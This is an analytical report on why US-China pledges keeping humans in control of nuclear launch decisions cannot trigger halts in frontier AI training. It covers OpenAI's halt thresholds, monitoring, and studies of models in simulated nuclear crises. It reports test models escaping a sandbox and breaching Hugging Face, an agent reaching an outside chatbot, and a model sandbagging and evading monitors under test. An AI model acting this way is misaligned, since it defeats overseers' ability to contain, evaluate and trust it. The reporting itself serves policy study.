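# Why a ban on AI nuclear launch authority does not become a trigger for halting frontier AI training

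## Launch authority, model training and halt triggers

Since November 2024 the United States and China have said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 they reportedly extended the principle to major military actions. The agreement does not require any artificial intelligence (AI) developer in either country to stop, delay or shrink a training run, because a rule on launch authority and a rule for halting training apply at different points. Understanding the difference requires knowing how a nuclear launch order comes about, how a company makes a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far), and what a rule for halting training would have to contain.

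### The path of a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. The American system is the best documented. China publishes far less about its own, but any nuclear force has to do roughly the same five jobs: warning, assessment, decision, order and execution.

Warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track objects in flight. AI could help separate real launches from fires, reflections and test flights. A false alarm from such a classifier would reach the people who make decisions about nuclear weapons, although the classifier itself would have no role in those decisions. During assessment, officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. AI could combine the sensor data with intelligence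 reports and estimate how likely an attack is. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one from a nearby submarine may take much less, so officers have only minutes and are strongly tempted to rely on software.

In the United States, the president decides whether to launch nuclear weapons and may consult advisers but needs nobody's consent. AI could provide decision support by gathering information, sorting it or recommending an action while a human formally decides. In principle, it could also make the decision. Staff then turn the decision into a short coded order that launch crews can authenticate. Software could route that order around damaged networks, and it could also be built to send the order unprompted when some condition is met. At execution, crews check the codes and fire. AI could plan flight paths for the crews or replace them.

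Launch authority is the power to decide on nuclear use and to have that decision carried out. The US–China statements (hereafter the human-control pledge) reserve that power for people. They therefore apply to the decision and to any machinery that would issue or execute an order no human had given. They leave each government free to automate warning and assessment as much as it wants.

### The path of a frontier model

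A frontier model starts as a neural network whose numerical weights are not yet useful. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in enormous amounts of text, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During and after both stages, staff and outside testers give the model problems to find out what it can do.

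Deployment means putting a trained model to work. It usually begins inside the company, where employees use the model for practical tasks, and continues with release to customers. Integration comes last, when a customer connects the model to its own data, tools and networks and gives it permissions, such as sending messages or only writing drafts that a person must approve.

Developers divide this sequence in different ways. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, described pre-training, post-training and product development in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the stages as research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to advance. Integration by a defence ministry would come after the last of those reviews.

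A use ban forbids using a technology for a stated purpose but leaves making and owning it lawful. The human-control pledge is a ban of this kind, and it applies when a model is integrated into a larger system. Suppose a ministry buys a general model and sets it to summarise radar reports for the officers who assess an attack. The pledge allows that. If the ministry then rewires the system so that the same model, with the same weights, can send an authenticated launch order on its own, it breaks the pledge, even though only the model's connections and permissions have changed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, lists a similar measure as one of the safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. The measure is to design the system so that the model has no channel through which it could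 do harm. The pledge requires this safeguard only for the launch channel.

A training condition applies much earlier. A developer must satisfy it before a training run may start or continue, when nobody may yet know who will buy the model or for what. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, the company wrote, the documents would amount to safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, though it called that standard an aspiration. A government can keep the pledge by instructing its own armed forces, but for a training condition it would need its AI companies to comply.

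One reason for early rules is that models can act before release. During RL and evaluation they write and run code, often with access to tools and networks. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, through a software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, as Business Standard recounts in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A ban on a particular end use would not have covered this case, because OpenAI had not released the models, at least not in the form under test, and no customer had integrated them into anything.

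### The four parts of a halt trigger

A halt trigger is an agreed finding that obliges the parties to stop specified training. It needs four parts: something to measure, a threshold on that measure, someone with the power to decide that a model has crossed it, and a statement of what must stop and until when. The threshold is usually a capability threshold, meaning a level of measured ability at which an obligation begins. The general idea is a few years old. A UK government paper on emerging processes for frontier AI safety described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific mitigations at each one, and being prepared to pause development if the mitigations were missing.

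A halt trigger differs from other training conditions mainly in what happens when evidence is lacking. Training continues unless there is a finding of danger, whereas a requirement to show safety first would prevent the run. A trigger therefore depends heavily on measurement, which tends to underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better tools and methods may later draw out more. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag without detection in adversarial tests, where the company pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI stressed that Astra did this under instruction and otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

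### The Astra case

Astra is also the best recent example of a capability threshold in use. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of the three areas of ability it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological ability is in a lower tier, for research, and concerns help with making weapons rather than command over them. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

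OpenAI makes the decision internally. A Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results alongside other evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. The instruction at Critical is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. All four parts are present, although OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt.

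On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, then unreleased. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. By acting before it had established that Astra had reached that level, the company moved the burden of proof. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but did not halt all further development. It also monitored every application in which Astra acted as an agent, including training and evaluation. Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), described the result as a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, which seems fairer than calling it a halt.

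Eleven days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and went ahead, while a significant number of other Astra workloads waited for engineers to move them into more secure environments. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. The monitoring system also included a small halt trigger. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

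The two-week pause, the most conspicuous stop and the closest to what people mean by a training halt, seems to have been caused more by the Hugging Face incident than by the capability threshold. In the August post, OpenAI gave both the incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it linked the pause to the incident, in which Astra had played no part. The stricter controls on Astra workloads did follow from the finding of 7 August.

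By then OpenAI had more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the test might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox to run commands on the host machine, and it raised an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

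OpenAI had already restarted the large RL run on 28 August, four days before it announced that conclusion, after new safety and security requirements were in place. Only some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. On 3 September, 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement, it released Astra with restrictions on advanced cyber work. The framework does not commit OpenAI to ending a line of development after a Critical finding. It treats Critical ability as a reason for stronger safeguards, which the company judged it now had.

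Later in September, OpenAI again paused training because of an incident rather than a preset threshold, after an agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached an outside chatbot. According to *Nach Hacks*, from the Swiss news agency AWP, the pause lasted eleven days, and training of the top models resumed on 1 October with stored copies of web pages in place of a live connection.

A company can also revise its own trigger. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the thresholds in it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes announced so far added requirements, but nobody outside the company had to approve them. The existing text allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must then rigorously confirm the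 facts, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but its restraint still depends on what other companies do.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took up that problem on 22 November 2026. He proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and chief executive Sam Altman backed him, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. The measure would be perplexity, along with others. Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, its logarithm is

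L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7.

The difficulty is N, the number of tokens by which the total loss is divided. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic, a rival developer, splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its per-token figure. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 700. If one developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first model scores 0.70 and the second 0.56. Dividing by characters instead would remove this distortion, provided everyone used the same passage, and Pachocki's "other measurements" allow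 for such corrections.

Pachocki's proposed trigger has a candidate measure, but Mint noted in *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* that he set no first limit or starting date. As an example of a milestone that could serve as an end point, he offered a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. International Business Times observed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) that the plan leaves open how to measure success and who would verify it.

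Even a finished version would bind only the companies that joined. OpenAI's pauses in August and September applied only to OpenAI, under rules it could rewrite. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took on any duty to stop a training run when a model reaches Critical, and neither has adopted any of the existing draft treaties for halting training.

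## What Washington and Beijing have agreed about human control

Washington and Beijing have adopted a handful of sentences about human control, none of them in a treaty. Most come from readouts, the summaries each government writes for itself after a meeting, and the rest come from speeches and a television interview. The sentences differ on what people must control and on how much a person must do for it to count as control.

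### Lima, November 2024

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes both statements and reports that China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. The Lima agreement on this point is the best-documented part of the record because both governments put it in writing.

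The two leaders affirmed a shared view but signed nothing, and under international law their statement is a political commitment at most. It created no duty to report, no right to inspect and no procedure for complaints, and either government could abandon it without a formal withdrawal. It has some political force, since a government that later automated its launch decision would be openly contradicting its own leader.

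The agreement was new mainly because it was between the United States and China. The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions, and Washington had spent months trying to overcome Beijing's resistance to nuclear arms talks. Asia Financial noted at the time that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

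### Washington, September 2026

The leaders said little more for nearly two years. Donald Trump, Biden's successor, visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to hold a government-to-government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that Xi raised human control of AI twice on 24 September. At the arrival ceremony, he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure "the development of AI is always under human control". In the talks, he said they should "maintain human control over AI technologies". Neither statement mentions nuclear weapons or armed forces. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added on social media that this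 was China's position too. The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) took the two men to disagree, with Xi showing some openness to boundaries and Trump apparently still opposed to them.

Human control then dropped out of the official results. None of the eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) concerns it. The seventh establishes an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), announced the same dialogue and channel. Both are arrangements for talking, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify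 using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology just before the fact sheet came out, described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement, and the fact sheet gives little reason to revise that description.

The two accounts also differed on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. Beijing's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American wording. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes this reply as neither confirming nor denying Trump's version. China kept using "AI" in its own list. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason for caution whenever an American official is the only source for a claim that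 Xi accepted something.

Xi's remark about "development" is the closest either leader has come to saying how AI should be built, rather than used. It is also close to a stock phrase. A text from Fudan University in Shanghai quotes Xi saying in general terms that AI must remain under human control at all times. He has not tied the phrase to any measurement or to a point in training at which anyone would have to stop.

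### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The following day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, while arguing that the agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". All three statements appear in the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

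No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which takes its account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control. It does not report that either leader agreed to anything about military decisions. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that the Epoch Times asked the White House for more information and had received no answer by publication.

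The extension from nuclear weapons to major military actions therefore rests solely on Bessent's televised account of a conversation, which gives only the American side. He was well placed to know, having worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials before the September summit, and nothing he described conflicts with Xi's public statements.

At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. He has also said that the two leaders "didn't get into definitions", which leaves open which operations are "major" and how much a person must do to be "involved". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*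 points out both gaps, and also the lack of any explanation of how anyone would monitor compliance.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a four-point declaration, and all three governments published nearly identical versions, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The leaders declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The other points covered reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel and the immunity of state officials from international courts. None of the points dealt with AI. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the nuclear sentence as a vow recycled from 1985. A written commitment to human control of launch decisions would have fit naturally beside that sentence,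 and at least two of the three governments had already endorsed the idea.

Bessent's Shenzhen wording is broader than the Lima wording but requires less. The Lima wording requires human control over one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's covers any military decision, or at least major actions, but requires only that a human be involved. An officer who receives a notice that software has chosen a target is arguably involved. Bessent even spoke of military decisions "that SI makes", which suggests a machine deciding with a person somewhere in the process. He was speaking off the cuff in an interview, so it would be unfair to read his words as if they were a statute, but there is no text to rely on instead.

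### National rules

American policy on AI in nuclear command is more detailed than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed on. The Biden administration's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The commitment therefore covers almost all of nuclear command, control and communications, from warning to execution. But it is executive policy, so a later administration can replace it.

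Congress followed in December 2024, five weeks after Lima, with section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The section states a policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires "positive human actions". The section does not create an offence or cut off money for a system that falls short. A 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied federal funds for launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, and Frudd reports that neither has passed. Meanwhile, the Pentagon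 is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

China has published much less about its nuclear command. Its best-known nuclear commitment, never to use nuclear weapons first, limits when its leaders may launch but not what software may tell them. Its position papers on AI deal with weapons in general. In its 2021 paper on military AI, China called on states to keep weapon systems under human control. In a 2018 paper submitted to the UN talks on conventional weapons, it defined lethal autonomous weapons by a list of features that included having no human intervention throughout a task and being impossible to switch off. Under that definition, a weapon with an off switch is not autonomous. If Beijing applied the same approach to nuclear command, a very small human role would count as control.

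### Seoul and the United Nations

Before Lima, the United States had tried to get China to accept its broader formula. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar commitment. That September, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that contained almost the same sentence. China attended but did not endorse it.

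China did not endorse the Seoul document, but two months later Xi accepted the narrower Lima wording, which keeps "human control" and drops "informing and executing". China may have objected to those words in particular. But the Seoul document covered military AI as a whole, and China had other possible reasons to hold back, including a general preference for the UN over meetings organised by American allies.

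In late 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Mexico and the other sponsors wanted humans to keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. More than a hundred states voted in favour. Russia also voted against, and China appears to have abstained.

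The United States voted against the resolution even though its own policy already ruled out automated launch. The sponsors had tied the subject to disarmament and brought it to the General Assembly, where states without nuclear weapons hold a large majority. Nuclear-armed states usually resist that approach. The Trump administration is also hostile to international rules on AI in general. VOA reports that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Washington has been more willing to promise human control in its own documents, or directly to Beijing, than to accept a General Assembly resolution calling for it.

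### Four cases

No government has defined human control for this purpose, so a working definition has to come from what the phrase is meant to achieve. A person has formal control over a launch decision if no launch can happen unless that person orders it. The control is meaningful if the person can also judge whether launching is right. This requires evidence that the software did not produce or filter, enough time to weigh that evidence, and enough knowledge of the software to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

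The Lima wording clearly requires formal control, but whether it requires more is open to interpretation. The table below uses the narrowest reading, which a government under pressure would probably choose.

| What the AI system does | Lima: human control over "the decision" | Shenzhen, in Bessent's words: a human "involved" | 2022 US review: a human in the loop for "informing and executing" |
|---|---|---|---|
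| Orders a launch | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Recommends a launch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people help to form the advice |
| Supplies the only warning data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people check the data |
| Passes on a human order | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people take part in carrying it out |

All three formulas exclude software that orders a launch on its own initiative. A harder case is a device that a leader switches on in advance, with instructions to launch if, say, the capital is destroyed and communications fail. The better reading is that the leader decides on a rule and the machine decides whether the facts satisfy it, although the device's defenders could argue that a human made the decision by switching it on. If its sensors wrongly showed that the conditions had been met, the device would start a nuclear war that no person had chosen.

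If a president accepts an AI's recommendation to launch, the president still has formal control, which satisfies the Lima agreement. This is true regardless of how the software reached its recommendation, how strongly the screen presents it or whether the president sees any alternative. The American formula goes slightly further. Advice to launch is critical to informing the decision, so a person would have to take part in preparing it.

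AI as the sole source of warning is the most serious gap, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, that the warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. These figures are invented, but a very rare event and a good detector are realistic assumptions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

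P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01.

About 99 alarms in 100 would be false. If a second system with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first, also reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real rises to about 91%. A leader who has only the first system can freely give or withhold the order but cannot tell which alarm is real. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because so small an attack made little sense and partly because ground radars had not confirmed it. An officer in his position might have no separate evidence to check the warning against if the same AI system combined the satellite and radar data into one estimate.

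The Lima wording permits AI to pass on a human order as long as the software delivers exactly what the president decided. The software must do so even under attack and on damaged networks. If it can alter a target or a time, or issue a message that crews accept as genuine, it can cause a launch that nobody decided on, and the case becomes the same as the first. A president who cannot cancel an order has also lost control of it. Section 1638 addresses this stage through its references to validated messages and positive human actions, whereas Lima does not mention it. American and Chinese experts have separately urged their governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

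### Automation bias

A person who has the final word may still contribute very little. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It leads people to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and to miss problems because the machine did not flag them.

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied how people rely on automation in a simulated flight task. Some participants had an automated aid that was usually right, and others had only the ordinary gauges. When the aid failed to mention an event, the participants who had it missed the event more often than those with only gauges. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though correct gauges were in front of them. Later work by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, on 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that the effect depends on experience.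 People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew more came closer to a balance between distrust and over-reliance.

Such experiments give students and members of the public low-stakes tasks, and a president facing a decision that could kill millions may well be more sceptical. Military practice is less reassuring. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the battery's software classified the aircraft as a missile. The crew had formal control, but they had very little time and had been trained to trust the system.

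If software wrongly recommends a launch with probability q, and the person in charge rejects a share c of its wrong recommendations, the probability of a wrongful launch is q × (1 − c). A person can have formal control whatever the value of c, even if it is zero. Someone who rejects nine wrong recommendations in ten cuts that probability by 90%, and someone who rejects one in twenty cuts it by 5%, yet both have made the decision in the sense that Lima requires. Time pressure lowers c, and so does a good record by the software, because a long run of correct advice makes the next warning harder to doubt. Having a human in charge may also raise q, if designers accept weaker software because someone is supposed to check it.

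Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, fears a similar problem outside the nuclear field. He told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions people must make, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations. An army that adopts AI for speed also has little reason to give its officers more time to question those recommendations.

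Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, has called for the two countries to agree on a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Their current positions differ. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons avoids the phrase and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. China's 2018 paper defines autonomy so narrowly that a weapon with almost any human role falls outside the definition. A shared definition strict enough to deal with automation bias would have to specify how many independent sources of warning a leader must have and how long officers get to examine them, but both governments keep those details of their nuclear forces secret.

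## Why launch authority does not correspond to any model capability

Suppose Washington and Beijing did agree on a strict definition of human control. It would describe sensors, officers and procedures, and none of these is a property of an AI model. A rule for halting training needs such a property. The argument that the pledge cannot supply one runs as follows:

Premise 1: A trigger for halting training must rest on something that evaluators can measure in a model.

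An AI system has launch authority only if people grant it by giving orders, setting permissions and connecting the system to the launch network.

Premise 3: Those orders, permissions and connections are not part of the model, so the same model can operate with them or without them.

Conclusion: No measurement of a model can show that a state has broken the human-control pledge or is about to break it.

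If a halt to training is supposed to prevent a danger, the evidence for it has to come from the models whose training would stop. This requirement can be disputed, since two governments could agree that both must stop training if either automates its launch decision. That would formally be a trigger, but it would depend on a change to a military's command system, and the halt would be a penalty unrelated to the violation. A company training a model for hospitals would have to stop, while the launch system could remain automated.

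The one exception to the claim that people grant launch authority would be a system that broke into a launch network and took the authority without anyone's consent. That would be a loss of control over AI, and it could happen even if the government had kept its promise not to grant the authority.

Whether a model can send a launch order that no human gave depends on both the model and how it is wired to other systems. A test of the model produces a score that does not depend on the wiring. When a ministry rewires its radar-summarising model to send launch orders, as in the earlier example, the model gains the ability to launch without a human order but its score stays the same, so no cut-off on the score can separate the two installations.

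A capability test doesn't measure launch authority, so it cannot detect a breach. It could still give useful warning of one if governments reliably handed over launch authority once machines became good enough. The Cold War provides one well-known case of how governments behave.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, is a Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear strike has killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union feared accurate American submarine missiles, which could hit Moscow with only minutes of warning. Colonel Valery Yarynich, the engineer who got Perimeter working, took over "a troubled system, partially automatic", according to a column about him in West Hawaii Today (2012). Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

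According to Yarynich, the system was nearly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether the communication links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and a set period, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, passed without further signs of attack, the system shut itself down on the assumption that someone was still alive to give orders. If the links were dead, it transferred launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

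Those officers, three of them according to the journalist David Hoffman, then had to decide whether to launch. If they did, small command rockets would fly across the country and transmit orders to the remaining missiles. The Soviet designers had automated the detection of an attack, the inference that the leaders were dead and the transfer of authority, but left the launch decision to people. An American or Chinese copy of Perimeter that kept the officers would probably comply with the Lima wording.

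The rule is short enough to write out. Let S mean that an official has switched the system on, E that the sensors have detected an explosion, L that the link to the General Staff works, and H that the duty officers choose to launch. Then

launch = S and E and (not L) and H.

A fully automatic version is the same rule without H. Removing the humans shortens the program, so this version needs the least computation even though it gives the machine the most authority.

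Soviet officials considered an automatic launch system, but their accounts of what became of it conflict. Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said in 1992 that the Soviets had judged automatic triggers too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, deputy director of a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed such a system and that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomey Korobushin. But Korobushin described a system that would launch every missile automatically once someone had activated it, which is hard to reconcile with his having advised against it. Hoffman and the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig both conclude that a human had to act before any launch, and their view is more widely accepted today.

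The Soviet Union never published a specification of Perimeter's computers, but the conditions indicate that they had to compare sensor readings with fixed limits, run a timer and test a communication line. Simple electronics of the period could do this. Radio was probably a harder problem. A year before Yarynich joined the project, his job was to find out whether a signal from a command post inside a mountain could reach the outside.

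A nuclear power could have delegated its launch decision to a machine about forty years ago, without any trained model. If most accounts are right, its leaders declined because the idea frightened them. No capability threshold for today's frontier models would have warned of that choice, because the machine had almost no capability to measure.

Perimeter's task was easy, though, because it looked for nuclear explosions that had already happened. A modern system might have to judge from ambiguous data whether an attack was coming, and the quality of the model would matter a great deal for that. Several research teams have tested how current models handle such judgements.

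### Models in simulated crises

The models in these tests are general-purpose, and most are the same products that developers sell for writing software and drafting letters. They acted as heads of state only because they were prompted to. None of them had launch authority, since every strike they ordered was only recorded in a data file.

Much of the later work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, copies of a single model played eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models, all long since superseded, and ran ten simulations of each model in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated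 early on, even when the scenario contained no initial conflict, and none showed a significant de-escalation afterwards. The researchers found no predictable pattern in the sudden jumps in escalation.

Greater ability did not make those models more aggressive. In the scenario without a conflict, GPT-4 took no nuclear action, while the weaker GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4-Base, a version without the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, did so in about 7%. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Because GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base are closely related, a trigger based on raw ability would probably have treated them the same way.

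Two years later, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against one another in 21 games. Each led one of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action at the same time. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

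At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2's behavior varied most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and won none. When a deadline meant it would lose by waiting, it used them in every game and won 75%. It reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

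The rules help to explain the high figures. After each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had taken the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so cautious players tended to lose. The rules cannot explain why the three models behaved so differently, which is Payne's more interesting result. But 21 games is a small sample. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from the effect of the scenarios' stories.

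*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on written scenarios instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varying which real country made the decision turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times by choosing from a fixed list of options. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

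*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a ten-round contest against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the contest as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run, including those in which it was already certain to win.

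All three 2026 studies included GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared across them. The studies used different units and some different settings, but those differences can't explain how widely the results vary.

| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
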